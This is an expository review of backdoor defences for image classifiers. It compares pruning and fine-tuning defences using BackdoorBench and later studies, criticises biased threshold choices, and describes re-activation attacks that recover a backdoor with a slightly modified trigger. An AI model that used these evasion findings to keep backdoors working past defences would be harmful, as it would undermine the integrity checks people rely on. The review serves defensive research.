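Researchers usually test their own pruning defences on attacks and settings they choose, and later tests often give different results. When Wu and Wang tested Adversarial Neuron Pruning on a blended trigger, attack success fell to 0.5%. In *Robust Backdoor Removal by Reconstructing Trigger-Activated Changes in Latent Representation* (2025), Iwahana, Yamasaki and colleagues tested the same defence on a blended trigger, using the same dataset and network design and five times as much clean data. The attack still succeeded 91.1% of the time.

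### BackdoorBench

BackdoorBench is a public collection of attacks, defences and test results that began in 2022. In *BackdoorBench*, Wu, Chen and colleagues (2024) describe an extended version with 20 attacks and 32 defences. They ran 12 of the attacks against 16 of the defences on four image datasets and four network designs, poisoning between 0.1% and 10% of the training data. This gave 11,492 attack-defence pairings, about three quarters of all possible combinations.

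One of their scores combines the two usual measurements:

$$\mathrm{DER} = \frac{\max(0, \Delta_{\mathrm{ASR}}) - \max(0, \Delta_{\mathrm{CA}}) + 1}{2},$$

where $\Delta_{\mathrm{ASR}}$ is the fall in attack success and $\Delta_{\mathrm{CA}}$ the fall in clean accuracy. A defence that changes nothing scores 0.5, and one that completely stops a fully successful attack at no cost scores 1. Like the 2018 game, the score weighs accuracy and attack success equally, so a defence that stops the attack but lowers accuracy by 40 points still scores 0.8.

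With 5% of the data poisoned, most defences weakened the backdoors in a PreAct-ResNet18 without much loss of accuracy. Most of them removed BadNets easily. The blended trigger, which dates from 2017, withstood most defences on all four datasets.

As the share of poisoned data grew, attack success after fine-pruning first rose and then fell sharply, so poisoning more data sometimes made a backdoor easier to remove. Ordinary fine-tuning showed the same pattern. Wu and colleagues examined an attack that leaves labels unchanged. With 5% poisoned data, the network already classified 99% of the fine-tuning pictures correctly, so fine-tuning barely changed it. With 10%, it classified 92% correctly, and fine-tuning changed it much more.

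This example may be a special case. The attack poisons only pictures of the target class, which makes up a tenth of CIFAR-10. If the 10% poisoning rate refers to the whole training set, every picture of that class had the trigger, and the network may never have learned to recognise the class without it.

Channel Lipschitz Pruning mostly did worse as the poisoned share of the training data grew. Wu and colleagues suggest that more neurons then carry the backdoor, which would be a problem for a method that deletes only outliers.

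### Five pruning defences on one network

Iwahana and colleagues ran a smaller comparison that shows where each method fails. They trained ResNet-18 networks on CIFAR-10 with 10% poisoned data and gave the defender 5% of the training data, all clean. The table gives clean accuracy followed by attack success, in per cent. The LIRA attack learns a faint trigger, and "weight change" is Lin and colleagues' two-stage defence.

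| Attack | No defence | Fine-pruning | Channel Lipschitz Pruning | Adversarial Neuron Pruning | Reconstructive pruning | Weight change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets | 93.8 / 100 | 93.7 / 100 | 91.3 / 33.1 | 87.9 / 2.7 | 93.2 / 6.9 | 29.2 / 91.4 |
| Trojan | 94.0 / 100 | 93.5 / 2.1 | 84.0 / 1.2 | 89.0 / 100 | 94.0 / 99.9 | 90.1 / 3.6 |
| Blended | 93.3 / 99.9 | 93.1 / 14.0 | 90.1 / 30.5 | 89.7 / 91.1 | 93.4 / 89.1 | 88.8 / 3.7 |
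| WaNet | 93.4 / 99.6 | 93.4 / 0.8 | 10.2 / 100 | 92.7 / 1.5 | 93.4 / 87.8 | 88.1 / 83.6 |
| Input-aware | 93.6 / 98.8 | 93.4 / 0.3 | 90.2 / 7.4 | 89.1 / 0.8 | 93.6 / 1.3 | 90.2 / 8.4 |
| LIRA | 94.3 / 100 | 93.9 / 0.2 | 88.6 / 3.9 | 90.8 / 99.9 | 93.8 / 91.0 | 92.1 / 93.8 |
| Average | 93.7 / 99.7 | 93.5 / 19.6 | 75.7 / 29.3 | 89.9 / 49.3 | 93.6 / 62.7 | 79.8 / 47.4 |

Here, a defence counts as stopping an attack if it brings attack success below 10% without losing more than 4 points of accuracy. Fine-pruning, the oldest of the five defences, stops four of the six attacks. Reconstructive pruning and the weight-change method stop two each, and the other two defences stop one each.

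A user would notice some of these failures. Channel Lipschitz Pruning left the WaNet network with an accuracy of 10.2%, about what a network would score if it gave every picture the attacker's label. But reconstructive pruning left the LIRA network almost as accurate as before, so a test on clean pictures would not have shown that its backdoor still worked 91.0% of the time.

The results also vary in ways that are hard to explain. The BadNets and Trojan triggers were both pictures of a sunflower, though the Trojan one was small and had a transparent background. Fine-pruning removed only the Trojan backdoor, while Adversarial Neuron Pruning removed only the BadNets one. Each pairing of attack and defence has a single result, so some of these differences may be due to chance in training.

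The order of the defences changes with the dataset. These are averages over the same six attacks, again with clean accuracy first:

| Dataset and network | No defence | Fine-pruning | Channel Lipschitz Pruning | Adversarial Neuron Pruning | Reconstructive pruning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-50 | 92.2 / 99.5 | 91.4 / 13.6 | 50.4 / 9.8 | 33.8 / 25.0 | 57.6 / 41.0 |
| German traffic signs, ResNet-18 | 94.2 / 99.0 | 94.8 / 65.4 | 80.7 / 52.0 | 84.2 / 59.4 | 87.6 / 14.5 |
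| Tiny ImageNet, ResNet-18 | 62.2 / 99.8 | 58.5 / 33.3 | 52.6 / 1.8 | 36.9 / 80.9 | 53.8 / 11.2 |

Reconstructive pruning left the most attacks working on CIFAR-10 with ResNet-18. On traffic signs, however, it was the most effective of these four methods, and fine-pruning was the least effective.

Some methods that only fine-tune the network did better than any of these. Sharpness-aware fine-tuning reduced average attack success on CIFAR-10 to 2.0% with ResNet-18 and 6.5% with ResNet-50, but only to 34.1% on traffic signs. Shared adversarial unlearning, which trains the network to resist small harmful changes to its inputs, reduced it to 2.6% or less in all three cases and lowered accuracy by between 1 and 4 points.

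Iwahana and colleagues designed the comparison to test a defence of their own, which also relies on fine-tuning. For each class $k$, they calculate the smallest shift $s_k$ in the inputs to the network's last layer that would give every clean picture that label:

$$\min_{s_k}\ \tfrac12\|s_k\|^2 \quad\text{subject to}\quad (w_k-w_j)^\top(\hat x_i+s_k)\ge 0 \ \text{ for all } i \text{ and all } j\neq k.$$

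Here $\hat x_i$ is the last layer's input for picture $i$, and $w_j$ are the layer's weights for class $j$. As in Neural Cleanse, an unusually small value suggests the attacker's target. The defender then fine-tunes the network until it labels the shifted pictures correctly. Average attack success was 2.4% or less on all three datasets.

### Thresholds chosen with knowledge that defenders lack

Every pruning method needs a threshold, and the defender has to set it without seeing the attack success rate. Wu and colleagues tested each defence against BadNets and the blended attack while varying one of its important settings. Attack success and clean accuracy depended very strongly on the threshold in Adversarial Neuron Pruning, Channel Lipschitz Pruning and the entropy detector. Two defences that make the network unlearn suspicious images were much less sensitive to the setting varied.

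A pruning threshold that works well on one dataset may not suit another. Iwahana and colleagues set the threshold for reconstructive pruning to 0.7 on CIFAR-10, 0.95 on traffic signs and 0.1 on Tiny ImageNet. For Adversarial Neuron Pruning, they used 0.2, 0.4 and 0.001 on the same three datasets.

For their own defence, they chose the weight of the second training objective after seeing how it affected both accuracy and attack success. On traffic signs they set it to 2.0 because some backdoors survived at lower values. A real defender cannot make that comparison, so the published results are probably better than a user would get.

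Fixed settings can also put older defences at a disadvantage. Iwahana and colleagues set the pruning ratio for fine-pruning to 20%, whereas in the 2018 experiments attack success stayed high until at least 68% of the layer had been pruned. In the BadNets network, fine-pruning lowered clean accuracy by only 0.1 points, so a defender following the 2018 procedure would probably have pruned further. The 100% attack success in that row is therefore weak evidence against the original method.

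Other defences also differed from their designers' versions. Iwahana and colleagues used a threshold of three standard deviations for Channel Lipschitz Pruning on every dataset, although its designers used five for Tiny ImageNet. The lower threshold deletes more neurons, which may be why the method removed nearly every backdoor on Tiny ImageNet but reduced accuracy by almost 10 points. They also replaced the special fine-tuning in the weight-change method with ordinary fine-tuning, because the original version greatly reduced accuracy in their tests.

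In *SoK*, Abad, Krček and colleagues (2025) review 183 papers on backdoor defences and list biased choice of settings among the main gaps in how researchers evaluate them. Tests would be fairer if they allowed every defence the same loss of accuracy and set each threshold using clean data alone.

### Attacks that do not expect the defence

In their review, Abad and colleagues found that researchers almost never test a defence against an attacker who knows about it. Most papers use only attacks that change the labels of poisoned examples, usually with a simple visible trigger. When the reviewers tested selected defences on harder datasets and against stealthier, adaptive attacks, the defences did substantially worse than their designers had reported.

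The six attacks in the tables above were not designed to survive a particular pruning rule either. Grond's high success rates against four pruning defences show that the choice of attack matters a great deal.

None of these comparisons tests whether the rank of the chosen neurons protects a backdoor. The five attacks that Abad and colleagues used do not select neurons. The Trojan attack in the tables is named after the Trojaning Attack of 2018, but Iwahana and colleagues stamped a fixed picture on the training images and let training determine which neurons responded.

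BackdoorBench includes a version of the Trojaning Attack that uses chosen neurons. Wu and colleagues report that the attack's success depends mainly on how many neurons the attacker uses, but they do not compare neurons of different weight or rank. None of these comparisons includes RobNet or the 2020 attack that selects neurons between two accuracy limits. The evidence that high-ranked neurons survive pruning therefore comes mostly from the designers of such attacks, who tested them against pruning by mean activation.

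### Small networks and few datasets

More than 73% of the defences that Abad and colleagues reviewed were tested on handwritten digits or CIFAR-10. Only about 20% of the papers used ImageNet-1K, a much larger collection of photographs in 1,000 classes.

Results on small pictures may overstate how well defences work. In BackdoorBench, most defences scored much lower on Tiny ImageNet than on the three datasets with fewer classes. After a defence had disabled the trigger, networks also had more trouble returning to the correct label as the number of classes grew.

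Some defences also depend on the network's design. Wu and colleagues note that Adversarial Neuron Pruning and the two pre-activation detectors use information from batch-normalisation layers, which vision transformers usually lack. BackdoorBench covers mainly image classifiers, and its developers plan to add language models.

### Recovering a backdoor with a modified trigger

A low attack success rate after a defence shows that the original trigger no longer works, but a slightly different trigger may still work. Zhu, Liang and Wu (2024), in *Breaking the False Sense of Security in Backdoor Defense through Re-Activation Attack*, measured how much of a backdoor remains with what they call the backdoor existence coefficient:

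1. They find the neurons in each layer of the backdoored network that the trigger affects most.
2. They compare how those neurons respond to triggered pictures before and after the defence, using centred kernel alignment, a standard measure of similarity between two sets of activations.
3. They rescale the result so that a clean network scores 0 and the undefended network scores 1, then average over the layers.

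In symbols,

$$\rho = \frac1N\sum_{l=1}^{N}\frac{S^{(l)}_{D,A}-S^{(l)}_{C,A}}{S^{(l)}_{A,A}-S^{(l)}_{C,A}},$$

where $N$ is the number of layers and $S^{(l)}$ the similarity in layer $l$. $A$ is the backdoored network, $D$ the same network after the defence, and $C$ a clean network. If the defended network has a similarity of 0.9 to the backdoored one and the clean network has 0.4, the layer scores $(0.9-0.4)/(1-0.4)$, or about 0.83.

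The coefficient often stayed high even when attack success had fallen almost to zero. The researchers then searched for a small change to the trigger, the same for every picture, that would make it work again. No pixel could change by more than 5% of its range. The table gives average attack success, in per cent, over seven attacks on CIFAR-10. In the third column the attacker knows the defended network's weights, and in the fourth the attacker can only query the network, up to 10,000 times per picture.

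| Defence | Original trigger | Modified trigger, weights known | Modified trigger, queries only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neural Cleanse | 57.2 | 97.6 | 71.6 |
| Neural Attention Distillation | 29.0 | 97.2 | 54.0 |
| i-BAU (adversarial unlearning) | 6.8 | 84.8 | 60.3 |
| Sharpness-aware fine-tuning | 4.4 | 96.0 | 75.1 |
| Shared adversarial unlearning | 2.1 | 91.5 | 43.2 |
| Feature shift tuning | 2.4 | 96.5 | 55.3 |

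An attacker could also run similar defences on their own copy of the network and design the new trigger there. This worked 70% to 99.5% of the time on average. One column of those results is doubtful because the seven figures for sharpness-aware fine-tuning are identical to the seven for i-BAU with known weights.

The search might succeed without any backdoor, since small changes to a picture can fool clean networks too. Zhu, Liang and Wu ran the same search on clean networks to check. When the weights were known, it succeeded 85.0% of the time on a clean CIFAR-10 network, compared with 93.9% on the defended ones. With queries only, the rates were 57.0% and 59.9%. Most of the effect on CIFAR-10 therefore does not require a leftover backdoor. The evidence of a leftover backdoor is stronger on Tiny ImageNet, where the search with known weights succeeded 39.8% of the time on a clean network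 and 71.0% on defended ones.

Adding random noise to every query offers limited protection. In a test on four of the defences, the strongest noise lowered clean accuracy to about 67–70%, while the modified trigger still succeeded 57–75% of the time.

All six defences retrain the network without deleting neurons. A deleted neuron cannot respond to any trigger, so pruning might leave less of the backdoor to recover, but only if it removes all the neurons that can carry the trigger's signal.

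Iwahana and colleagues found that a backdoor can return after pruning even when nobody changes the trigger. They used their calculated shifts to rank neurons and pruned a traffic-sign network with a BadNets backdoor. Attack success fell from 100% to 0.3%, but rose to 98.8% after they fine-tuned the network on clean data. Enough of the backdoor must have survived pruning for fine-tuning to restore it. In the 2018 experiments, by contrast, fine-tuning had weakened what pruning left behind. In the new tests, averaged over six attacks, fine-tuning after pruning raised attack success from 35.0% to 58.7% on traffic signs but lowered it from 16.8% to 0.2% on Tiny ImageNet.
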